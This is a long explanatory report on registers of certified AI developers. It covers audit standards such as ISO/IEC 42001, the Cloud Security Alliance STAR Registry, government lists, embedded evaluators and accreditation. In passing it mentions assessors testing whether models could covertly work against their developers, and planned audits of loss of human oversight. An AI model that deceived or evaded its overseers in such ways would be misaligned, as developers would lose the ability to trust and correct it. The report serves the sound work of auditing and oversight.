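# Registers of certified AI developers and the recognition of audit results

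## What a register of certified AI developers would be

A register of certified AI developers would be a public list of companies whose safety practices an approved auditor has checked against an agreed standard. Each entry would show what the company's certificate covers and whether it is still in force. Regulators, customers and insurers could then rely on one audit of a company instead of each ordering its own. The idea mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody runs such a register for them yet.

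Users, policymakers, investors and insurers all need some way to tell whether the safeguards an AI developer has promised actually exist, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Governments want proof of safety too, but their requirements differ. New York will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, California gives them 15 days, and Illinois will add an independent audit from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In November 2026 Australia's government announced that it would legislate to make frontier companies allow independent evaluation of their models, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Piper Alderman.

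Developers arrange outside scrutiny one contract at a time. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how they divide the work. Apollo Research, for example, will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. The jobs overlap little, but they produce separate reports rather than a common certificate that an insurer or foreign regulator could accept as it stands.

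Outsiders need auditors who can examine confidential material and report a conclusion about it. Publishing all the evidence would not remove that need, because some of it would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models to make biological or chemical weapons. Some of the riskiest systems may run only inside the company, where people testing the public product cannot examine them. Much of the remaining evidence takes an expert to interpret.

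If many outsiders can share that conclusion, the savings could be large, especially for organisations with no AI safety staff of their own. Brundage and colleagues add two further arguments. First, thousands of products are built on a handful of frontier models, and an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. Second, careful developers spend more than careless ones, who can make the same claims, and a signal that buyers trust would let careful developers recover some of that cost. This reasoning is sound enough if the signal deserves buyers' trust, but it is drawn from other industries rather than from measurements of how AI buyers behave, and several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI.

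A certificate or listing may create false assurance, meaning confidence that the underlying audit does not justify. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives a simple case in which an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests only what falls inside it and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the mechanism is plausible regardless. A register could make the problem worse by reducing a report full of qualifications to one line on a list. It can also keep displaying a finding that is out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, because developers keep changing the systems.

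### From standard to listing

Fernhill, an invented company, trains a large general-purpose model and sells access to it. A hospital group wants to use the model to draft letters to patients but will not sign a contract until it has some proof that Fernhill works safely.

Before anyone can check Fernhill, somebody has to write a *standard*, a document with requirements specific enough that two competent people would usually agree on whether a company meets them. A requirement to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) is too vague, but a requirement to store the weights so that no single employee can copy them is closer.

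Fernhill then hires an auditor. An *audit* is a structured examination, by someone other than those responsible for the work, of whether a company meets stated requirements. The auditor reads internal records, interviews staff and perhaps tests the model. How deep this goes varies a great deal, and Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to express the depth of an audit and the confidence it supports:

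- At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor leans heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 brings more access to non-public information and a look at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote, in January 2026. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

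So the bare word "audited" covers a very wide range.

If Fernhill meets the requirements, a certifier issues a certificate. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that an organisation, product or process meets a named standard. Every certificate has a *scope*, which specifies the products, sites, practices and dates it covers. Fernhill's might cover security and pre-release testing at its main office for three years, but not a coding model that a subsidiary runs. A *management-system certificate* confirms that a company has certain procedures and follows them, but the certifier doesn't test how the company's products behave, so Fernhill could legitimately hold one and still sell a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

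The hospital group has never heard of the certifier, so a higher body assesses the certifier. *Accreditation* is that body's formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. The accreditation body does not assess Fernhill itself.

The hospital group is a *relying party*, meaning anyone who uses a certificate or listing to make a decision. *Recognition* is a decision by a regulator, buyer or scheme to accept an audit result that it did not commission. If the group recognises Fernhill's certificate, it can skip its own audit, or at least the part that the certificate covers. Under *mutual recognition*, two or more bodies agree to accept each other's results, so regulators in two countries might both accept Fernhill's certificate. If nobody recognises the certificate, it saves no audits and Fernhill has gone through an extra one.

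Finally, the register's operator enters the result. A *register* is a maintained public list of organisations that hold a given status, with the terms and current state of that status. Maintaining the list is the demanding part, because if the certifier suspends Fernhill in March, the entry has to change in March. The hospital manager who looks Fernhill up sees only the entry, which may not show that the standard was vague or the audit shallow.

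### Developers, models, auditors and pledges

People use "register", or its twin "registry", for lists that differ in what they contain and in what it takes to get onto them.

A public list of developers does not necessarily certify them. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), New York must publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement with the state, starting on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and risks a penalty of $1,000 a day if it fails to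 file. The act separately requires these companies to publish safety frameworks, but a place on the list depends on filing the statement, whatever the quality of the developer's safety practices. The list is still the closest existing thing to an official public register of frontier developers.

Other lists name auditors. In May 2026, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems for weaknesses, and planned to launch it by the third quarter. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that assessors will look at a firm's technical competence, good standing and finances. California's registry of AI auditors is the same type of list. Developers can use such a list to choose a tester, but customers can't use it to find out which developers have hired one or what the tester found.

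Lists of pledges record what companies have said they will do, but they are the easiest to mistake for certification because they carry the names of the best-known companies. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which each company will set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two signatories could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, which is Desai's main complaint. The "Paris call for AI safety and security" is a similar list, backed by six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The companies agreed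 to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta have not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

The most developed proposals are for lists of models, and these proposals use much of the vocabulary of certification.

### Reporting a model and passing a check

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes a register that would show governments who is building the most powerful AI systems. Developers would have to register any model above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4. They would confidentially disclose the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model itself. Deploying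 or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, giving customers a reason to ask for evidence of registration. The scheme would not necessarily impose any substantive requirement beyond registration. The paper presents registration as a first step, after which governments might require licences for particular uses, such as running a power grid.

A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) worked out the idea in detail. Each entry would include the computing power used in training, the origin of the data, the security measures around the model and the results of the developer's own tests. Developers would register before public deployment, confirm or update the entry twice a year, and face fines set as a share of annual turnover if they did not comply. The paper states explicitly that the registry should include no licensing requirements or mandatory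 standards, and that it should mostly collect information that already exists.

Under either plan, a developer whose tests had produced alarming results could still register the model if it reported them truthfully. A company can be certified only if an outsider has also compared the facts with a requirement and found that the company meets it.

A model registry gives confidential information to the government and keeps most of it from the public, whereas a register of certified developers would leave the evidence with the company and its auditor and publish the verdict. Fernhill's hospital customer could learn little more from a model registry than that the model was registered. Since using an unregistered model would be illegal, every model lawfully on sale above the threshold would be registered, so registration would not help a buyer tell a careful developer from a careless one. This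 is not a defect in a tool meant to inform governments, but it becomes a problem if sellers start to advertise "government-registered" models and buyers take that to mean "government-approved".

Reporting has a large practical advantage over certification because it can start before anyone agrees on what safe practice is. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing depends on a meaningful set of standards.

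*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle ground, a public registry of certificates and test results for AI systems, grouped by intended use so that buyers could compare similar systems. Hiring tools might report measures of fairness between groups of applicants, and self-driving cars the distance they cover without a crash in conditions typical of human driving. A public office would define the tests, but providers would run them, largely by automated means, to keep costs down for small firms and academic groups. Because providers would be testing their own systems, the results would not be audits in the sense used here.

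Their registry lists systems, but Brundage and colleagues give reasons to certify whole developers instead. They argue that risk also comes from computing hardware and company governance, and that a model can do harm without being released. A test of one product would not detect theft of the model's weights or managers overruling the safety team. This is a good argument for assessing the company, but a company-level certificate does not replace testing a particular model, and a buyer who wants to know how the product behaves would still need both.

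### The position in December 2026

No register certifies the safety practices of the leading AI developers against a common standard, though there are voluntary public lists of AI certificates, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry.

After a meeting on 3 December, the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The order of the dates is awkward because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards for the controls the auditor is to assess. Those standards are internal, but the signatories have said they will meet regularly to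 establish shared standards and best practices, which might produce a common yardstick.

A new industry body could offer a more direct route. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that frontier developers submit models to a standards organisation for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Hassabis also expected companies to value the prestige of being tested. That prestige would come from being important enough to test rather than from passing.

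By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, and went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no established news outlet had reported a launch by 6 December. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. This would provide a common standard and a way to approve those who check against it, both of which are now missing. But certifying auditors would first produce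 a list of auditors, and the published accounts of the plan do not mention a list of developers that have passed.

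## AI certificates and public lists that exist today

Developers can already get an AI certificate without waiting for the planned Standards Authority. The main international one is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. Some leading developers hold this certificate, and a public registry displays it. But the standard was written for any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a sole trader upwards, and not specifically for frontier developers.

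### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Under the standard, a company makes a series of decisions that it has to write down, act on and revisit.

The company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. It may choose a single division, in which case "top management" means the heads of that division. Top management adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibility for carrying it out and provides the staff and money.

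Next, the company sets its risk criteria, the rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It works out what could go wrong for itself, for individuals and for society, estimates where it can how likely each harm is, and compares the results with its criteria. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect people, both when used as intended and when misused in foreseeable ways.

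To reduce a risk, the company picks measures called controls, such as keeping event logs, setting requirements for data quality or giving staff a way to report concerns. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them. The company doesn't have to use them all, but it must compare its choice with the list and justify anything it leaves out in a document called a statement of applicability. Managers then approve the risk that remains. After that, the company audits itself, corrects failures, and repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals or when something significant changes.

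As is usual with a management-system certificate, the company sets most of the rules it is audited against. For example, the control on testing requires a company to define how it will check an AI system and specify the criteria, but the standard doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, decides that its model may get a drug's name wrong in one patient letter out of 500. An auditor could object if Fernhill never ran the test, or if the model failed it and Fernhill released the model anyway without following its own rules. But ISO/IEC 42001 itself doesn't prohibit an error rate of one in 500. The standard also doesn't limit how a model may behave, such as how much help it may give someone planning a cyberattack.

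Leaving out thresholds is sensible for a standard that has to suit both a frontier developer and a dentist's office with a chatbot, since no single error rate could apply to both. The procedures have some value for a frontier developer too. A company that must record who accepted a risk, and on what evidence, will find it harder to ignore the risk or to deny later that it knew. But the missing thresholds are a serious gap for a buyer comparing developers, because two certified companies may accept very different levels of risk.

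### How a company gets and keeps the certificate

Certification takes two audits. In Stage 1 the auditors mainly read documents to see whether the company is ready, and in Stage 2 they look for evidence that people do what the documents describe. They report any failures to meet the standard (nonconformities), and the certifier then decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a yearly surveillance audit that takes a third as long as the first review, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

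The yearly visits are also narrower. They concentrate on how the company operates, evaluates and improves its management system, and they check only a sample of the annex's controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. To keep the certificate beyond three years, the company goes through another full audit. The certifier can also suspend or withdraw the certificate before then, under procedures that a companion standard covers, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

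A yearly cycle is slow for frontier AI. A developer may release several models between visits, and the auditors may not look at the records for any of them until customers have been using the models for months. In the meantime, the standard requires the company to reassess its own risks whenever it proposes a significant change. The auditors can check afterwards that it did so, but they do not approve the release.

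### The STAR Registry, from pledge to Level 2

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that promotes good practice in cloud and AI security, runs the best-developed public list on which AI companies can post their certificates. The list, called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), began with cloud providers, so that each could publish its security answers once instead of filling in a separate questionnaire for every customer. A register of certified developers would aim to avoid repeated work in the same way, on a larger scale. The Alliance extended STAR to AI in October 2025, and companies can now be listed in several ways, which involve very different amounts of checking.

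The AI Trustworthy Pledge is the easiest option. A company itself affirms that it agrees with four broad principles (safety, transparency, ethical accountability and privacy), and the Cloud Security Alliance gives it a digital badge and displays its logo, according to the Alliance's *Organizations Committed to the AI Trustworthy Pledge*. The Alliance treats the pledge as a precursor to Level 1 and lists its signatories on a separate page from the registry.

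At Level 1 the company answers a long questionnaire about its AI services and publishes the answers. The questions follow the AI Controls Matrix, the Alliance's catalogue of security and governance measures. The version issued in July 2026 has 247 control objectives and 320 questions (Colby, 2026, *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*). It assigns each control to one or more parties, such as the cloud provider, the model's developer, the company that builds an application on the model, or the customer. The hospital group that wants Fernhill's model could therefore see which protections Fernhill accepts responsibility for and which it leaves to the hospital. No outsider checks the answers at this level, but a customer can hold a company to a specific published answer more easily than to a general promise.

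A company can then submit the questionnaire to Valid-AI-ted, an automated scoring service in which a language model grades the answers. Jim Reavis, the Alliance's chief executive, called it a quality check when he introduced the original cloud version (Reavis (2025), in *Valid-AI-ted*). A Valid-AI-ted badge means that the self-assessment meets the Alliance's benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Trustethica* (2026), an entry for a small AI governance company, gives the level, the questionnaire version and the date, and marks the self-assessment as Valid-AI-ted.

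The software assesses only what the company wrote. If Fernhill stated clearly and in full that no single employee could copy its model's weights, and this was false, the scoring would not detect it. A company can also retry the cloud questionnaire. Non-members pay $595 for up to ten attempts, with detailed feedback on each result, and corporate members pay nothing, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)*. The feedback that helps an honest company write a fuller answer also helps a careless one write an answer that passes. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) reports that the Alliance shares the detailed scores privately with the company that submitted the questionnaire, so customers see the badge but not the scores.

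Level 2 adds an outside auditor. When it opened on 20 November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, a completed AI questionnaire and a passing score from Valid-AI-ted, the software that graded the questionnaire. The auditor examined the management system, but these requirements did not include having an outsider verify each questionnaire answer. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them and set a date for fixing them.

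The Alliance has since changed the design. In March 2026 it published the Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), under which a certifier assesses the AI controls themselves as part of an ISO audit. This is a clear improvement. By November there were four routes to Level 2:

- The company adds the AI controls to a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It does not need ISO/IEC 42001.
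- It adds them to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
- It combines both ISO certificates with the AI controls.
- It adds them to a SOC 2 report, a type of security report that accountants prepare and many business customers already know.

Each route also includes a scored questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* presents the choice as depending on which certificates a company already has and what its customers expect. Because companies have this choice, buyers can no longer assume that "Level 2" means an audited AI management system. Even specialists can miss the change. Colby, who works for an audit firm, wrote in August that a company could reach Level 2 only with ISO/IEC 42001.

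The scope matters as much as the route. Microsoft was one of the first two companies at Level 2, along with the customer-service software company Zendesk. Its result covered Microsoft 365, its office software. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025) describes the result as an ISO certificate paired with published and scored questionnaires. Someone who remembers only that "Microsoft is Level 2" could easily apply the result to a Microsoft model or service that nobody has assessed.

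It is hard to establish how many AI companies the registry lists. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* mentions over 3,400 assessments, but that figure describes the older cloud programme that the AI scheme builds on. When Andesite AI, a cybersecurity company, reached Level 2 on 28 January 2026, it was only the third company in the world to do so, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026), which is not a strong source for a worldwide count.

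### A certificate for agents, and a plan for catastrophic risk

On 30 June 2026 the Alliance announced that companies already on the registry could add a certificate called AIUC-1 to their entries. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as handling a customer's refund from start to finish. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the certificate, certifies, audits and insures agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a business seeking to obtain and keep the certificate undergoes quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, and a yearly review of its operational, legal and technical controls.

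AIUC-1 fills part of the gap that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves, because it involves testing the product's behavior four times a year. Some caution is warranted because the Alliance contributed to the standard it now displays, and the company that certifies agents also sells insurance for them. The insurance could make the testing stricter, since an insurer loses money when an agent it covers fails, but it also gives the company a commercial interest in certifying many customers.

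AIUC-1 certifies a specific AI system or product, so a buyer needs to know which one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Ada* (2025) shows the certificate for Ada, a company that sells customer-service agents. The text beside it describes AIUC-1 in general terms but does not identify the product or give the date of the last red-teaming round. The entry is dated 22 July 2025, but that is when Ada joined the registry, eleven months before the Alliance announced AIUC-1 listings.

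None of these certificates deals mainly with the dangers of frontier models that concern governments most. The Alliance is preparing an addition to the AI scheme on catastrophic risk, with support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work. The addition will cover loss of human oversight, uncontrolled behaviour and other large-scale, irreversible harm, and will concentrate on what auditors can test in systems already in use, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). The Alliance plans to develop validation methods through December 2026, run pilot assessments and train assessors in the first half of 2027, and publish registry entries in the second half, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI*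 (2026).

If the Alliance keeps to that schedule, it could be the first to publish entries about catastrophic risk. But the April announcement did not include the text of specific controls, so it is too early to judge how demanding they will be. The focus on systems in use would also leave out unreleased models, so it suits companies that deploy agents better than it suits frontier developers.

### Reading Anthropic's entry

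Anthropic was among the first companies to post an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on the registry. Companies upload these certificates themselves, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). The entry is short enough to go through in full, and this is what the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) contained on 1 December 2026:

- The name is that of the company, "Anthropic, PBC" (PBC stands for public benefit corporation). No product or model appears beside it.
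- A short description covers the effect AI will have on the world and Anthropic's mission. It reads as the company's account of itself and is no evidence of how the company works.
- "Listed Since: 10/21/2025" records when the entry went up. Anthropic had announced the certificate nine months earlier, so this is not the date of issue.
- "Partner Entries" is the heading over the certificate. The Alliance uses it for certificates that other bodies issue and maintain, so the Alliance is passing on somebody else's finding.
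- "ISO/IEC 42001 v1.0" identifies the standard, with a sentence about its purpose that would fit any holder. The "v1.0" seems to be the registry's own label, since ISO identifies editions by year.
- The last line gives 21 October 2025 as the date on which somebody "created or renewed" the listing. It doesn't distinguish between the two, and it doesn't show whether a surveillance audit has taken place since.

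The certifier's name, the scope and the expiry date, which the hospital group would need most, are all missing. The group could find some of these elsewhere. Anthropic (2025) names the certifier as Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body. Schellman is the firm run by Desai, who warned about favourable reports on narrow scopes. Anthropic also provides the certificate through its Trust Center, a website for security and compliance documents. If the certificate dates from around the announcement, the normal three-year term would end around the start of 2028.

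Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and sends readers to a different page for consumer products. The certificate may also cover the consumer versions of Claude, but the commercial page doesn't establish that it does.

A reader may conclude from the entry that Anthropic posted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and, with the help of the company's announcement, that an accredited certifier found a working management system for AI within some defined part of the business. The entry does not show how any Claude model behaves, how well Anthropic protects its model weights, or whether it keeps the promises in its safety policy. A quick reader of the announcement could miss this limit, because it lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as one of the key elements of the framework.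 That phrase describes what Anthropic does, and the certifier's job was to check the procedure rather than confirm the results.

In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance listed the same certificate, with the same date, under the heading "STAR Level 2" and the words "Third-Party Audit". A buyer who saw this might reasonably have thought that Anthropic had reached Level 2 of the AI scheme, although the entry contained no scored questionnaire. By December the certificate had moved to "Partner Entries", which is more accurate, but a buyer who had saved the earlier result would have had no reason to look again.

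Comparing two developers on the registry is even riskier. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) contains a self-assessment of cloud security for products such as ChatGPT Enterprise, but nothing specific to AI. Posting is voluntary, so a missing certificate shows only that the company has not posted one. Although OpenAI's entry looks weak next to Anthropic's certificate, the two entries do not show that Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's, or even that OpenAI has had fewer audits.

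### Lists that governments run

An official list carries more authority than a voluntary one, and a buyer may assume that a government has checked every developer on it for safety. Of three prominent official lists, only China's depends on tests of an AI system's outputs.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a provider to carry out a security assessment and register if its service is open to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people. The provider does the first round of testing or hires someone to do it. Local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then review the application before the national office approves it. The regulator publishes the names of registered services. It counted 302 at the end of 2024 and has added many since.

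*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, sets pass marks for the tests. A provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. These pass marks make the Chinese scheme more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, because all providers have to meet the same ones. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

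The numbers mostly reflect a check on content. The document's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringements of people's rights. A foreign hospital could learn from the public list that a model had passed a screening for content the Chinese government considers unacceptable, some of which the hospital would object to as well, but it would learn little about whether the model gives sound medical advice. Because such services are legally required to register, the public list, like the proposed model registries, does not help a buyer choose among the lawful ones.

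The Dubai AI Seal measures business activity. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, a government body, launched it in 2025 for AI companies licensed in the emirate. The Centre verifies the companies' identities and sorts them into six tiers based on factors such as their AI work, the specialists they employ and their contribution to the local economy. A large company could therefore rank above a small one that tests its products far more carefully. Dubai announced that its government departments would contract only with AI companies that hold the seal, which created strong demand for it without making safety a requirement. Buyers elsewhere could understandably mistake the seal for a safety mark.

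The European Commission publishes a list of companies that have committed to the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can use to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The first version appeared in August 2025 with about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign. Companies join the list by submitting a signed form, and the Commission does not first check whether they already follow the code.

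The code's chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. The chapter applies only to models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, and many signatories do not make such models. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only this chapter and not those on transparency and copyright, which the Commission notes beside its name. The Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules on these models in August 2026, so a company that ignores what it signed may now face consequences. This makes the list more useful than a simple pledge, though a name on it still records only a promise, which the Commission may check later.

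### Assessors inside the laboratories

The deepest outside scrutiny of frontier developers is not tied to any of these lists. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrow pieces of confidential information from its reports, but it cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

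METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes its own findings, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication, so it has some control over what the public reads, as Anthropic does under its own arrangement.

Assessors with this kind of access are much better placed than a visiting certifier to notice a problem missing from the company's paperwork. They can follow up an unexpected result, whereas a certifier works through the clauses of a standard in a fixed number of days. They may also see models that customers never will. A good report from METR or Apollo would be far more useful than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to somebody who wants to know whether a frontier model might deceive its operators.

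This kind of assessment is harder for others to use, though, because the assessors do not measure the company against a shared list of pass-or-fail requirements. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would at least grade the depth of such work on a common scale, but neither company's arrangement depends on them. An insurer that wanted to use METR's findings on Anthropic would have to read the report, decide which parts affected the risk it was insuring, and allow for whatever Anthropic had removed. It would then have to do the same with four sets of findings for OpenAI.

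## How auditors are accredited and certificates recognised across borders

An insurer that relies on METR's findings about Anthropic has to judge for itself whether METR is competent. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that many companies are unsure which firms to hire to check their compliance with the growing number of AI rules. Older industries deal with both problems through accreditation, and a chain of agreements lets a buyer in one country rely on an auditor from another.

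### How an accreditation body checks a certifier

Accreditation bodies are usually national. Britain has UKAS, Germany has DAkkS and India has NABCB. The United States has several competing bodies, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which accredited Anthropic's certifier.

A certifier applies for accreditation to do a particular kind of work, such as certifying AI management systems, and the accreditation body first reviews its documents. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is the form for this step in India. The certifier lists where its procedures address each clause of the relevant standards, and NABCB's assessors mark each clause as met or not. Assessors then visit the certifier's office, review files from past audits and interview staff. They also observe a real audit to check whether the certifier's auditors follow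 its procedures.

Accreditation lasts up to five years, with visits in between, and covers only the kinds of work the assessors examined. If a certifier later falls short, the accreditation body can suspend it. For example, under its *F660 Transition Requirements and Gap Analysis* (2026), UKAS will suspend certifiers of privacy management that miss the deadline for moving to a new standard. The suspension lasts up to six months, after which UKAS will withdraw their accreditation for that work if they still haven't met the requirements.

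Each kind of organisation in this system has its own international standard:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Use competent assessors, sell no certification or consulting, keep the decision separate from the assessment, and publish who holds accreditation and for what |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Stay independent of clients, use auditors who know the field, audit in two stages and return every year |
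| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products | Evaluate the product against stated requirements, leave the decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation, and control the use of the certification mark |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Use methods that demonstrably work, calibrate equipment, estimate the uncertainty of results and compare them with other laboratories' results |

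Certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates work to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, so they check a company's procedures. A certifier working to ISO/IEC 17065, which covers products, processes and services, would need evidence about a particular model, probably from a laboratory that meets ISO/IEC 17025. When a company calls its certifier "accredited", a buyer should therefore ask what kind of certification the accreditation covers.

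Under the impartiality rules in 17021-1, a certifier may not offer consulting on management systems. If it has carried out a company's internal audits, it should wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited. It may not suggest that hiring a certain consultant would make certification easier, and it has to document threats to its impartiality, including financial ones. These rules remove some obvious conflicts of interest, but the client still pays the certifier. Accreditation bodies also work from samples and don't repeat the certifier's audits, so they can easily miss a poor audit.

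### Following a certificate from Britain to Italy

Suppose Fernhill, the fictional developer, is British and the hospital group that wants its model is Italian. A UKAS-accredited certifier has issued Fernhill an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The hospital manager has never heard of UKAS, but Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, has good reason to trust it because accreditation bodies inspect each other.

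In a *peer evaluation*, a team from other countries' accreditation bodies examines a national accreditation body against ISO/IEC 17011. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, scheduled 21 of these evaluations for 2026 and had completed 12 by the end of June, according to its *EA Report to Global ACI and Regions* (2026). Most were periodic re-evaluations or dealt with new kinds of work. The evaluation of UKAS was only to extend its recognition to biobanks, which store biological samples. Accredia had a similar visit and was due for a full re-evaluation later in the year.

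A body that passes can sign the association's multilateral agreement. Signatories treat certificates from each other's accredited certifiers as equivalent to those from their own. Of the association's 47 members, 44 have signed, and each signature covers only specified activities. Tunisia's accreditation body, for example, had to pass a further evaluation before its signature could cover the certification of people. A similar worldwide arrangement connects Europe with other regions. The world organisation was due to re-evaluate the European association in the second half of 2026.

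The hospital group is therefore relying on several layers of checking, but only the certifier has looked at Fernhill. Peer evaluators assess how strictly UKAS supervises certifiers, so they have no way of knowing whether Fernhill's safety team is any good.

UKAS sums up the aim as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere," but some certifiers hold several accreditations for the same work. BSI, a large British certifier, announced that it was the first in the world to hold three for ISO/IEC 42001, from the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies. If one accreditation were enough everywhere, the other two would add little. BSI may partly have wanted the publicity, but its choice suggests that some customers still prefer an accreditation body they know.

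### Checking that the certificate is genuine

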